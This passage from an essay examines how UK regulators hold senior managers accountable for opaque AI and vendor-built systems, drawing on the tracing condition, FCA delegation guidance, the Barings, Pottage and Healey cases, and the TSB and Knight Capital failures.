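People are culpable for their ignorance when they chose it or failed to correct it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the usual example of a drunk driver. She may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink knowing that she would drive. She would not be responsible if someone had secretly drugged her tea.

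They apply the same reasoning to a pilot who relies on automatic equipment to avoid collisions. He ought to check beforehand that the system will let him do what he may have to do, or have others inspect it for him. If he skips this check and the system later prevents him from avoiding a crash, he may be to blame. But he has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if he did his part and they did not do theirs, responsibility moves to them. Designers must not make this check impossible or unduly difficult.

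A chief operating officer who never asked for the vendor's test results is at fault for her ignorance, as a drunk driver is for his impairment. If she asked and the vendor hid a defect it knew about, she is more like a driver whose tea was drugged. An executive who did not know enough to ask the right question falls between these cases, but she is still at fault if she could have hired someone who knew what to ask.

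Defenders of the regime also say that the executive accepted the job, along with its salary and its risks. Her salary might justify making her bear a loss, as an insurer does in return for a premium, but it cannot make her guilty of something she could not have prevented.

A better reply is that the executive can refuse to use the system, which gives her back some of the control that Matthias thought people had lost. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the outcome. An executive who puts an unexplained model in charge of customers' payments has likewise chosen to rely on it. This reply assumes that she had the power to refuse. If she inherited the system last month, or the chief executive overruled her, her only option was to resign, which is a lot to demand.

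### The tracing condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these ideas into a requirement for any system that acts with some independence. They developed it for autonomous weapons but mean it to apply more widely. Under their "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must meet two requirements:

- they understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have;
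- they understand, or are in a position to understand, that other people may legitimately blame them for those effects, given their role.

The same person has to understand the technology and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody meets both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap.

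The same thing could easily happen at a bank. The vendor's engineers know that the fraud model is poor at judging people with short payment histories, but they consider blocked cards the bank's responsibility. The chief operating officer has signed a Statement of Responsibilities and believes the vendor's sales presentation. Having signed, she would find it hard to deny that others may blame her, but she knows no more about the model than she did before. So critics are right that naming her is not enough.

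The condition also gives the regulators some support, because it requires knowledge of what the system can do and what it may cause, not of how it reached each decision. It is a condition for human control of the system, not a test of whether a particular executive deserves a penalty. An engineer at the vendor might satisfy it even if the executive did not. That would benefit the bank's customers but would not make it fairer to fine her.

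### When nobody in the firm can explain the system

If the bank's data scientists have tried and failed to find out why the model blocks the payments it does, and the vendor could not have told them, the chief operating officer's ignorance of the reason is not culpable. She can be at fault only for not knowing what she could have learned, such as how often the model is wrong and which customers it wrongly blocks.

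The argument that the executive could have refused to launch the model holds up better, because she could have known beforehand that nobody could explain it. But this only makes her responsible for deciding to take a risk, which is not in itself a reason to blame her. If she launched the model untested, she did not know how likely it was to fail, and she deserves blame for that even if nothing goes wrong. If she had the tests and limits that regulators ask for, the risk may have been reasonable, and a rare failure would not show otherwise.

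The executive would still owe an explanation. Matthias notes that calling someone responsible can mean that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that she is a proper target for resentment and censure. The executive can explain why she approved the system even when nobody can explain the system itself. It is reasonable to demand that explanation in every case and to penalize her only when it is bad.

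An opaque model can also meet the tracing condition if testing has enabled someone to know its capabilities and likely effects. If the model behaves so erratically that nobody can foresee its effects, no one meets the condition, and the bank shouldn't use the model for anything that matters. Innovate Finance's complaint that inexplicable models conflict with the regime is correct for such models, although the conflict seems worth keeping.

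### Paperwork, scapegoats and refusals

The objection that naming an executive is ineffective would apply even if every penalty were deserved. The worry about paperwork arises because regulators rely largely on records to prove a case. A manager who fears an investigation therefore has a reason to commission reports whether or not she reads them. Five years later, a test report she filed unread can look the same as one that changed her mind.

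Scapegoating does practical as well as moral harm, because it can end an inquiry too early. Elish cites Jerome Lederer, a leading investigator of air accidents, who objected in 1974 that "pilot error" did not explain why an accident had happened. He wanted investigators to distinguish, for example, errors caused by the aircraft's design from errors due to ignorance. A finding that "the chief operating officer failed to take reasonable steps" could also leave the cause unexplained. If the bank treats her departure as the fix, her successor inherits the same model and vendor contract.

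Unfairness may also weaken a regime. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that tribunals may find it hard to enforce responsibility that the law assigns to people who lacked the relevant control.

Officials have given the most attention to the claim that personal accountability deters firms from using AI. Rathi and Edwards, the heads of the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote in *Tech, trust and teamwork* (June 2025) that firms worry about who is responsible when another company built the AI tool. They said this "can lead to reluctance", especially under the senior managers regime. Lewis Silkin's *Harnessing AI and technology to deliver the FCA's 2025 strategic priorities* (2025), a summary of an FCA speech, reports a similar concern among firms that ambiguous governance frameworks could stop them from innovating.

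These are reports of what firms say, and none of them measures the effect. The closest thing to a measurement is a survey of 118 financial firms by the FCA and the Bank of England, which Rathi and Edwards also cite. It found that 85% were using AI or planning to, 33% named data protection as a constraint, and 20% named FCA regulations. The last figure covers all FCA rules, not just personal accountability. At a meeting with industry leaders in May 2025, the two regulators heard very little about specific regulations standing in the way, and concluded that the main obstacles were uncertainty and lack of familiarity.

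High overall adoption could still hide reluctance to use AI in ways that affect customers. Lewis Silkin reported that most firms were using AI internally and not in ways that could benefit customers. Fear of liability for harming customers would produce this pattern, but the FCA had a simpler explanation from its own experience, that internal processes are often easier to develop. The FCA's *Regulating for growth* records that firms said its live testing service for AI would help with "first-mover reluctance", and 51 applied to join. A firm may be reluctant to go first for commercial reasons unrelated to its executives' liability.

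A proper measurement would require counting the projects that firms dropped, finding out why, and comparing them with projects at similar firms outside the regime. It would also require separating good projects from bad ones, because the regime has worked if the chief operating officer refuses a model that would have blocked every newcomer to Britain.

### Where the two views part

Almost everyone in this argument agrees that an executive should not escape responsibility by refusing to ask questions, and that she need not be able to read the code. They disagree about what else the law requires of her. Holding her accountable is mostly fair if "reasonable steps" means only the steps a competent manager could take with an opaque system. It is unfair if regulators treat the harm itself as proof that she failed, or expect her to have understood what her specialists could not. The Mills Review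 did not settle this. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail financial* (2026) reports that the review called the senior managers regime an important safeguard but found the wider framework under strain as AI systems act with more autonomy. According to CMS's *The Mills Review*, respondents wanted no rule changes specific to AI, but how to apply "reasonable steps" remained an open question.

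They also disagree about whether assurance, meaning evidence such as tests, audits and monitoring, can replace understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to have learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly, but it relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves. Testing it on more photographs of the same kind would never have exposed the fault, though one photograph of a husky in snow would have. Regulators can reply that a competent tester varies the background, and critics can answer that somebody first has to think of checking for the problem, as with the newcomers whom the fraud system blocks.

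The remaining dispute is whether the threat of liability makes executives decide better or only more defensively. The answer depends on how people behave when they know they will have to answer for a decision, so neither philosophy nor the firms' own accounts of their reluctance can settle it. Researchers have studied this behavior in experiments.

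## What a senior manager may delegate in law

The chief operating officer will leave all examination of the fraud system to the bank's head of data science, who will pass parts of the job to his team and to the vendor. British law allows this, but she must still choose suitable people, follow their work and step in when something looks wrong. Regulators and judges have written a good deal about how much a manager must understand to do that, nearly always with human subordinates in mind.

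### The UK rule and the FCA's guidance

SC3, one of the four conduct rules that apply only to senior managers, covers delegation. The FCA's *COCON 2.2 Senior manager conduct rules* requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps to ensure that she delegates "to an appropriate person" and oversees that person's work effectively. The PRA's *Senior Manager Conduct Rules* state the rule in the same words.

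The FCA's *COCON 4 Specific guidance on conduct rules* is not binding, but it shows how the regulator interprets the rule. Under the guidance, a senior manager may delegate an issue, or authority over part of the business, to people who report to her or to others, including outside contractors. Before she does so, she needs good reason to think that the delegate knows enough to handle the matter and has time for it. The FCA gives the example of a compliance department with only enough staff for everyday work. It would be unreasonable to send that department a complex or unusual problem without first making sure it could cope. Similarly, it might be unreasonable to delegate to a brilliant head of data science who has only two overworked analysts.

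A senior manager can delegate work but remains responsible for it. She has to make sure that she receives reports, and question them where appropriate. If progress is slow or the answers are poor, she may have to deal with the problem herself, by adding staff, giving the job to someone else or bringing in outside help. The FCA says that a judgement that turns out to be wrong is not a breach if she thought about the delegation properly and reached a reasonable conclusion.

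### What she has to know

The FCA says in the same guidance that a manager is unlikely to be an expert in every aspect of a complex financial business, but should understand the business well enough to understand its risks. In an area outside her expertise, she should consider whether she or the people she works with can explain the issues adequately. If not, she should get an independent opinion from elsewhere in the firm or outside it.

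A senior manager can rely on other people's expertise, but she needs some understanding of her own and must maintain it after she delegates. The FCA calls this "an appropriate level of understanding" and does not define it, but its examples of misconduct give an idea of the minimum. They include ignoring an issue after delegating it, failing to require adequate reports, and accepting "implausible or unsatisfactory explanations" without testing them.

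A senior manager may need very little technical knowledge to notice that an explanation is implausible. Suppose the head of data science reports that the fraud system now catches nearly every thief and blocks no honest customers. Anyone who knows that a stricter system usually produces more false alarms would doubt this. A finance director could learn about that trade-off in an afternoon without knowing anything about neural networks.

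The FCA also expects a senior manager to act on what experts tell her. When she learns of a possible breach in her area, she may need an expert opinion on whether the systems are adequate. If an independent review recommends improvements, she should see that the reasonable ones are made in good time, and she may weigh cost against benefit in deciding which those are. Commissioning a report and leaving it unread is therefore risky, because she may fail to carry out a recommendation it contains.

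The FCA says that if a manager cannot arrange adequate cover for a vacant post, it may be appropriate to limit or suspend the activity. This could matter a great deal to a small technical team. For example, a bank whose only specialist in the fraud model has just resigned might have to use simpler rules until it finds another.

### How the FCA judges reasonable steps

The FCA's manual on penalties sets out the factors for judging a senior manager's steps under the duty of responsibility. The FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017) says that these factors have applied since 3 May 2017 and that the regulator can combine a case under that duty with one under the conduct rules. The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* lists eighteen considerations. Several repeat the guidance on delegation and expert opinion, but others go further.

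The FCA considers whether it was reasonable for a senior manager to delegate the matter at all, but does not say what she should keep for herself. It also considers whether, on taking up a responsibility, she assessed the existing controls and then monitored them, "corroborating, challenging and considering the wider implications" of what people told her where appropriate. Other considerations are whether she had a proper handover and what she knew, or should have known, of regulators' concerns.

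To establish who was responsible, investigators look beyond the Statement of Responsibilities to minutes, emails, recordings and interviews. They would probably find out if the head of retail banking had in practice been giving orders about the fraud system for a year.

Under the conduct rules, the FCA will not discipline managers for other people's acts if they delegated and supervised appropriately, or simply because something went wrong in their area. It must find them personally culpable, meaning that their conduct was deliberate or fell below a reasonable standard at the time. These limits do not cover the duty of responsibility, where the FCA must instead show that the manager did not take the steps a competent manager would have taken in her position. In both kinds of case, the FCA will not act over behaviour that it considers consistent with the guidance, or other material supporting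 the Handbook, that it had published at the time. The AI examples of October 2026 might qualify as such material. If so, a manager could rely on them for this protection as well as for evidence of good practice, but she would still have to show that she understood "enough" to challenge her staff.

### Passing bad news upwards

The FCA has not changed its guidance on SC3 since the regime began in March 2016. In April 2026 it added guidance to SC2, the neighbouring rule on compliance, about how information reaches the regulator. A senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm tells the FCA what it is obliged to report about her area, and that employees, officers, agents and contractors in that area pass on such matters in time for the firm to disclose them promptly. She does not have to hand over legally privileged documents, but she cannot withhold the underlying facts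 merely because a lawyer has also written about them.

The draft would have required people to report "without delay". Some respondents thought this was stricter than the other senior manager rules, and the FCA removed the phrase.

The word "contractors" may matter most to the chief operating officer. If a vendor's engineer working in her department notices that an update is blocking thousands of honest customers, it may not be enough for her to say that he never told her, because an investigator could ask whether she had given him someone to report problems to. It is less clear whether the guidance covers an engineer at the vendor's headquarters who has never met anyone from the bank.

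### Barings and the duty to understand

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million on unauthorised trades. He ran both the trading and the office that recorded and settled it, so he could hide his losses in a secret account. His superiors in London believed that he was exploiting small price differences between exchanges in Singapore and Japan, which should involve very little risk. He reported enormous profits from this, and the London office kept sending him the cash he requested to support his positions.

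The government then asked the High Court to disqualify several of the bank's executives from acting as company directors. They included Ron Baker, who ran the division to which Leeson's trading belonged. In 1998 the judge, Jonathan Parker, ruled against them. *In Re Barings Plc* contains three propositions that lawyers still cite:

- Directors have a continuing duty, together and individually, to know and understand the company's business well enough to do their jobs.
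- They may delegate to people below them and trust those people's competence and integrity "to a reasonable extent", but they must still supervise the work.
- How much supervision they owe depends on the facts, including the director's own role.

The judge also rejected what he called the "lowest common denominator" approach, in which a director who was grossly incompetent in his job argues that he could have managed an easier one. The chief operating officer likewise could not defend herself by arguing that she would have been a good head of branches.

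Leeson's superiors at Barings needed to ask how a trade with almost no risk could make so much money and require so much cash, and they didn't need his skill as a trader to ask it. Under current FCA guidance, managers should demand explanations for unusually profitable business and test any explanation that seems implausible, which is close to what a competent supervisor at Barings would have done.

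Barings is a limited precedent for the chief operating officer because the court was deciding whether people were fit to be company directors, not whether they had broken a financial regulator's conduct rule. The Court of Appeal later said that a director could be unfit without any proven breach of duty. But the FCA's eighteen considerations include whether a senior manager met her obligations under the general law, so a tribunal could use the judge's propositions in the chief operating officer's case.

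Other English cases apply the same principle. Outer Temple (2022), a barristers' chambers, quotes a ruling that delegation is permissible and often necessary, "but not total abrogation of responsibility". CMS's *Delegation or abdication?* (2005) reports that the deputy chairman and the chief executive of Finelist, a listed company, were disqualified for three and four years. The deputy chairman had failed to deal properly with serious allegations about the finance director and the company's finances. How much a board may delegate depends on the organisation. Birketts notes that in the case of the failed charity Kids Company, the court accepted that large charities with volunteer directors often have to delegate more, but a chief executive still works under the board's supervision however much authority she has.

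### Pottage and the limits of suspicion

In September 2006, John Pottage became chief executive of two wealth management firms belonging to the Swiss bank UBS. He made an initial assessment of the business on arrival, according to the Law Gazette's *Financial services*, and in July 2007 he ordered a comprehensive review of its controls, risk reporting and governance. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, decided to fine him £100,000. As Comsure summarises the FSA's case, he should have investigated enough at the start and monitored enough afterwards to see sooner that the firms needed a "Systematic Overhaul".

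The FSA did not accuse him of taking part in the compliance failures. The dispute was over whether a reasonable chief executive would have ordered the review earlier than he did.

The Upper Tribunal, which hears challenges to the regulator's decisions, cleared him in April 2012. It required clear evidence that he should have done more and found none. JD Supra explains that he took an active part in committees and reasonably accepted his colleagues' assurances, and that nothing showed he needed to "dig deeper". City AM's *FSA loses case against senior UBS banker* quotes the tribunal's finding that his responses to problems as they arose before July 2007 "were reasonable steps".

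Pottage's case fell under the Approved Persons Regime, but it is still useful. Pinsent Masons' *FSA "did not establish misconduct" from alleged CEO compliance failures, tribunal says* quotes the principle that the FSA accused him of breaking, which is almost word for word the present SC2. The FCA's *APER 4.6 Statement of Principle 6* shows that the guidance on what a manager should know has also changed little. But a new chief executive should not assume that he could do exactly what Pottage did, because the FCA now expressly considers whether a manager assessed and monitored the controls when taking up the job. This is close to what the FSA said Pottage had not done well enough.

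Leeson's profits at Barings were themselves a reason for suspicion, whereas the tribunal found no comparable sign that Pottage's colleagues were wrong. The two cases suggest that a manager may trust competent people until she has reason not to, provided she knows enough about the business to recognise such a reason.

### Healey and the documents a director must read

The directors in the Australian case *ASIC v Healey* lost even though they had relied on experts whom they had no particular reason to distrust. They sat on the boards of the Centro group, which owned shopping centres, and in 2007 they approved accounts that described about A$2 billion of debt as long-term when it was due within a year. The accounts also left out large guarantees that the group had given after the end of its financial year. The finance staff had made these mistakes, and the auditors, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had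 missed them.

The directors argued that they had relied on qualified people and a sound process, and that their board papers were long and complicated. In 2011 Justice Middleton of the Federal Court of Australia held that they could use expert help but could not rely on it completely. Because the law required the directors themselves to approve the accounts, they had to read and understand them and compare them with what they already knew about the company. They had seen enough about Centro's debts to notice that the figures were wrong, and they did not need to be accountants to know the difference between a debt due this year and one due later. The length of the papers did not excuse them, because a board can control how much information it receives. The judge declared that the directors had broken the law, but he did not fine or ban the non-executives.

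No British statute requires a chief operating officer to approve a fraud model the way company law requires directors to approve accounts. But if her bank's own procedures require her signature before launch, the reasoning in Healey could count against her. Suppose the vendor's test report includes a table showing that the model wrongly blocks newcomers to Britain ten times as often as other customers, and she knows that the bank has just launched an account for newcomers. Her data scientists have missed the connection, but she knows enough to see it, and a tribunal might well expect her to have read the table.

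The comparison fails when no document reveals the defect. The Centro directors could have found the mistake by reading, but an executive could read everything written about an opaque model and still not find the reason for a particular decision.

### Hong Kong's named officer for trading systems

The Hong Kong Securities and Futures Commission's Code of Conduct makes a firm's senior management primarily responsible for proper standards and procedures. When the Commission decides how far an individual is responsible, it considers the person's actual or apparent authority over the business in question. Under the Code, senior managers should understand the nature of the firm's business, its internal controls, its policy on taking risks and the extent of their own authority.

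For electronic trading, the Code is more specific than anything in the FCA's guidance on delegation. Under paragraph 18 and Schedule 7, which have applied since January 2014, a firm must manage and supervise the design, development, deployment and operation of its trading systems. At least one responsible officer, or executive officer at a bank, must have overall charge of managing and supervising the system. The firm also needs a formal governance process that includes its dealing, risk and compliance staff. For algorithmic trading, it must use suitably qualified people to design the systems, and it must train their users, test the systems before deployment and be able to stop them from sending orders.

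The Code calls for technical skill in the people who build and operate the system, and for supervision from the named officer, who need not be one of the designers. Because that officer needs a licence, the Commission has vetted the person who is accountable for a trading algorithm, even if it has not vetted the Manager-In-Charge of information technology, whose department maintains the algorithm.

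Critics of naming executives could object that this arrangement separates technical knowledge from accountability, which is the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned about. The compulsory testing and shared governance reduce the gap by giving the officer regular opportunities to learn what the system can do, though whether she learns depends on her.

### A stepwise test for delegation

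The six steps below combine the FCA's guidance, the three main cases and the Hong Kong rules, using the chief operating officer's fraud system as the example. No court or regulator has put these sources into a single test.

1. Choice of delegate. She should have good grounds for thinking that the head of data science is competent to oversee this particular system. Years of experience with credit scores may not be enough if the new model reads customers' emails.
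2. Scope. Everyone should know, preferably in writing, what she has handed over and what she has kept. It would be sensible for her to keep the decision to launch the system and the decision about how many honest customers the bank will tolerate blocking, because these involve more than engineering.
3. Resources. The delegate needs enough time, staff and money, and access to whatever the vendor is willing to disclose. If he lacks them, she should provide them or reduce what the system does.
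4. Reporting. She should receive figures that she can interpret, such as the number of payments wrongly blocked in each group of customers. Staff and contractors also need a way to reach her between reports.
5. Challenge. She should ask questions, compare the answers with what she knows about the business, and get an independent opinion when neither she nor her colleagues can judge an answer.
6. Response to warnings. When there are signs of trouble, she should act in proportion to them. That might mean an investigation, an outside review, a lower cap on blocked payments or switching the system off.

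The FCA's guidance suggests that she should not face discipline if she took all six steps and the system still failed. Much would depend on the fifth and sixth steps. Pottage won because he had responded reasonably to what he knew, whereas Barings's executives failed to ask questions when they should have had doubts. But a manager who neglects the fourth step may never receive a warning to respond to, and the FCA treats failing to require adequate reports as misconduct in its own right.

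### When the delegate cannot explain the system either

Under the FCA's guidance, a manager who does not understand something should consult her colleagues first and then an independent expert. This assumes that somebody can explain it. But when a model is opaque, the head of data science may say that nobody knows why it blocked a particular payment, and an outside expert may agree.

This answer is plausible because it is true. It is an open question whether it is "unsatisfactory" in the FCA's sense, and what she would then have to do. She can ask the outside expert whether anyone else could do better, and have the system's behaviour tested. That ought to be enough if what remains unexplained is occasional mistakes within a limit the bank has accepted. If the system keeps blocking newcomers and nobody can find out why, further questions won't help, and a competent manager would probably restrict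 it or turn it off.

It is also unclear what counts as a warning. Leeson's superiors could have compared his profits with what such trades normally earn. The chief operating officer may have no similar benchmark for a new kind of model, and its worst fault may produce no symptoms until it causes harm. On the reasoning in Pottage, a lack of warning signs would count in her favour. A regulator could reply that a competent manager knows such models can fail without warning and looks for faults. This reply seems stronger where the danger was common knowledge in the industry when she acted, but no tribunal has had to decide between the two arguments.

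The model itself is not a delegate either. The FCA writes about delegating to "individual(s)", whether employees or contractors, so letting software decide which payments to block is better seen as a matter of effective control under SC1 than as delegation under SC3. This difference could affect how much the senior manager may rely on the software. Jonathan Parker allowed directors to trust their subordinates' competence and integrity to a reasonable extent, which partly spared them from checking everything. Software has no integrity to trust, so she could justify relying on it only with evidence of how it performs.

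One enforcement case involved automated advice. In a decision notice about the financial adviser Andrew Page, the FCA alleged that his firm had let outside companies feed customers' details into software that produced pension recommendations, with "little meaningful oversight". Page challenged the decision in the Upper Tribunal. Even on the FCA's account, he could have understood the software, because it recommended high-risk investments to customers who met criteria he had approved. The case against TSB's former chief information officer concerned a supplier whose readiness people could have checked. In neither case had the executive asked every sensible question and found that nobody could answer.

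## What went wrong at TSB and Knight Capital

In April 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, because he had relied too heavily on a supplier's word that a new banking platform was ready. Like the chief operating officer with her fraud system, he was responsible for technology that another company had built. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) and its annexes detail what the supplier told him, what he did with that information and what the regulator thinks he should have done.

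### The plan to leave Lloyds

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in June 2014. It had about 5.2 million customers and still rented its core computer systems from Lloyds under a contract that could run until 2024. In March 2015 the Spanish bank Sabadell made an offer for TSB. Sabadell had bought other banks and moved them onto its own platform, Proteo, and it expected to save money by doing the same with TSB by the end of 2017.

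Proteo worked in Spain, but TSB needed a new version for Britain. TSB's executives recognised that this version would have to be "proven at scale". Two Sabadell subsidiaries, together known as SABIS, would design, build, test and run it. TSB would move most of its data in a single weekend, and going back to the Lloyds systems after that would be practically impossible.

Before TSB hired Abarca in October 2015, he was Sabadell's chief process and information officer and chief executive of SABIS Spain, which took on the contract to build the platform. He started designing the migration while he held those jobs.

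At TSB he held the SMF18 function. His Statement of Responsibilities made him responsible for the bank's information technology and for designing and managing the migration. He shared responsibility for the PRA's outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but the relationship with SABIS was his responsibility. He also owned the risk, listed in the bank's risk register, that the migration would make its services unstable and harm customers. TSB's responsibilities map specified that executives remained accountable for their parts of the migration even when they delegated the work. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards had wanted documents like these, and they left little doubt about who was in charge.

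### Warnings from the supply chain

SABIS used 85 subcontractors to deliver the platform, including 11 that supplied functions the outsourcing rules treat as critical or important. TSB had no direct contracts with these companies for the work, so it depended on SABIS to manage them. SABIS had no experience of managing British subcontractors, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), the separate decision against the bank.

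In October 2017 the chief risk officer warned the board in a monthly report that TSB still could not tell how much risk it was taking on from SABIS and its suppliers. SABIS conceded that TSB might not be able to see enough of that risk. By February 2018, two months before the migration, SABIS had not finished developing its method for managing suppliers. TSB later judged SABIS ready on this point because it had completed "sufficient tasks", and left the remaining tasks until after the migration.

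TSB also had warnings from services that customers were already using. It had moved a few of them to the new platform early, including the mobile app, cash machines and the system for fast payments between banks, and had trouble with every one. In October 2017 a report by Abarca and other executives found that some of the incidents came from defects that testing had missed, and that recovery had been too slow. The problems eased somewhat but continued into early 2018, and TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could deliver the much larger migration still to come.

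Under the stepwise test for delegation, Abarca had adequate reports but did too little to challenge SABIS or respond to the warnings. He was not reckless about the timetable, and was instrumental in postponing the migration that TSB had first planned for November 2017. The replacement plan had 15 principles to reduce the risk, mostly through testing, but the programme soon fell behind it too. In January 2018 the bank's own risk team warned that migrating in April would mean departing from three of the principles. The PRA accepts that Abarca and TSB always intended to wait until everything was ready, so the dispute is about how he satisfied himself that it was.

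### The letter of 5 April 2018

TSB had asked SABIS for "comfort" that the new platform would meet the agreed service standards. On 4 April SABIS asked the four subcontractors it considered critical to confirm that they were ready, and three did so within a day. SABIS wrote to Abarca on 5 April with early results from its performance and resilience tests. It reported the three confirmations and said it expected no difficulty getting the fourth. A few tests were unfinished, but SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable that we will not find any cause for concern".

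According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the subcontractors' confirmations were partly "forward looking statements of good intention or expectations" rather than reports of completed work. All but one came with caveats about tasks or tests still to be done. A supplier's prediction about an unfinished test is much weaker evidence than a test result, especially when the supplier wants the project to go ahead. SABIS did not pass the confirmations to TSB at the time, so Abarca had only SABIS's description of them, and he did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically.

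The fourth subcontractor replied on 10 April. That day, the TSB board met to decide whether to give Lloyds formal notice, which would end TSB's option to run a copy of the Lloyds systems instead. SABIS completed the unfinished tests on 17 April. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter, or for further confirmations from the subcontractors, before the board made its final decision the next day.

### One paragraph of an attestation

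TSB had designed its own procedure for deciding whether to go live. Each executive answered a set of questions about readiness, stored the evidence in an online data room, and signed an attestation. These went into a 972-page memorandum that recommended going ahead. The attestations were identical, except that Abarca's had an extra paragraph about SABIS.

In that paragraph, dated 17 April, he wrote that SABIS was prepared. He said it had confirmed that it would have done everything its contracts required before the migration and would be ready to do the rest afterwards. He ended with "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon", but gave no reason. He did not attach the letter, which was in the data room but not in the directors' papers.

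The board relied on Abarca to vouch for SABIS, Abarca relied on SABIS, and SABIS relied on its subcontractors. A director who read only the attestation would not have known that the letter was twelve days old, that it partly described expectations, or that several of the confirmations behind it were conditional.

### The failure and the fine

TSB migrated its data over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The transfer succeeded, but many customers then could not use the app, internet banking or telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. Some of the online problems eased considerably within three days, but the PRA says the disruption affected 1.9 million customers and that the bank took until 10 December to resolve it.

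The PRA found that Abarca had broken Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which covers compliance, because he did not take reasonable steps to make TSB follow the outsourcing rules. He did not make sure that TSB reassessed SABIS after the early problems, did not obtain enough assurance about SABIS and its critical subcontractors, and relied on the letter without investigating further or challenging it. The subcontractors' contracts met the outsourcing rules, but the PRA held that a bank must also oversee the work in practice. It concluded that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for a chief information officer in his position.

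The PRA calculates fines in five steps:

1. It takes away any profit from the breach. Abarca had made none, so this figure was zero.
2. It sets a percentage of the person's annual income according to the seriousness of the breach. It chose 15% of £777,356.86, which it rounded to £116,600.
3. It adjusts for aggravating and mitigating factors. Abarca had cooperated and had a clean record, but the PRA did not think this justified a reduction.
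4. It can increase the fine to deter others, which it considered unnecessary here.
5. It gives a discount for early settlement. Abarca received 30%, which left £81,620.

He therefore paid roughly a tenth of one year's income. The PRA did not find that he was dishonest, or that he had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly. The PRA and the FCA had already fined the bank a total of £48.65 million in December 2022, including £18.9 million from the PRA after a settlement discount.

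### Whether a better letter would have helped

Abarca would have needed no technical knowledge to ask for an updated letter, read the subcontractors' confirmations and attach them to his attestation. This supports the regulators' view that an executive can oversee work she could not do herself. It is less clear whether these steps would have prevented the failure.

The new platform ran on two data centres, which were supposed to operate together so that key systems would keep running if one failed. TSB had planned to test them together, but in the weeks before the migration it accepted a proposal from SABIS to test only one. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, TSB's technology staff made this decision informally, did not record it, and did not report it upwards because they did not see it as a risk. After the migration, errors in how the two centres were configured to work together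 interrupted customers' sessions on the app and internet banking.

An updated letter on 17 April could truthfully have reported that SABIS had completed the tests, and the platform would still have had these errors. To find the problem, Abarca or somebody working for him needed to ask what the tests had left out. The answer was in the final test report, which arrived only on the afternoon before the board met. It noted that the tests of the digital services had used one data centre, but the memo about the tests did not mention this explicitly.

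The PRA did not include the decision about the data centres among Abarca's failings. It says his failings "contributed significantly" to the disruption, although it attributes the technical problems directly to configuration, capacity and coding. Whether he broke the conduct rule depends on the steps he took, not on whether better ones would have prevented the disruption. But banks have much more to learn from the case than to demand stronger letters from their suppliers.

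TSB also had more than 40 reports from external consultants, and its risk and audit teams carried out many reviews of their own. Some of the internal reviews were limited in scope or described only the position on a particular date, and the PRA found no evidence that anyone had discussed these limits with the board at certain crucial moments.

### An expert who settled

Abarca had run a technology company that was part of the supplier he was supposed to oversee, so his case does not show how the PRA would treat an executive who lacked technical expertise. His failing was accepting an assurance without challenging it. The chief operating officer might have done the same through ignorance, but replacing her with an engineer would not guarantee better questions. It may even be harder to question former colleagues, although the PRA did not say that Abarca's past affected his judgement. In its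 case against the bank, the PRA did blame "undue reliance" on SABIS as a member of the same group.

Abarca settled, so no tribunal tested the PRA's view of what a reasonable chief information officer would have done. He might have argued that he had already delayed the migration once, that the bank had several layers of review, and that he and TSB were still talking to SABIS and the critical subcontractors until the last days. John Pottage persuaded the Upper Tribunal with broadly similar arguments, although Abarca had received clearer warnings. Settling early saved Abarca £34,980, and a contested hearing could easily have cost him more than the whole fine. The PRA's notice is good evidence of what it expects, but it has less authority than a judgment.

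In the TSB case, too, people could have established the relevant facts. An engineer could have tested both data centres together and reported the result without having to explain a system that its own builders did not understand.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the failure in an October 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

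The software was a router, a program that divides a customer's order into smaller orders and sends them to exchanges. It still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that signalled when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg would still work without it.

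In July 2012 Knight added new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time, but a technician did not copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, because Knight had no written procedure that required it.

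When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Once trading began, the technology team tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which turned on Power Peg on them too.

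Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had not connected it to anything that would stop the orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limits either, so whoever was watching had to know them already. The chief operating officer's hourly cap on payments blocked by a model she cannot explain is likewise useful only if the software enforces it. She can have somebody test that without understanding the model.

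### What Knight's chief executive certified

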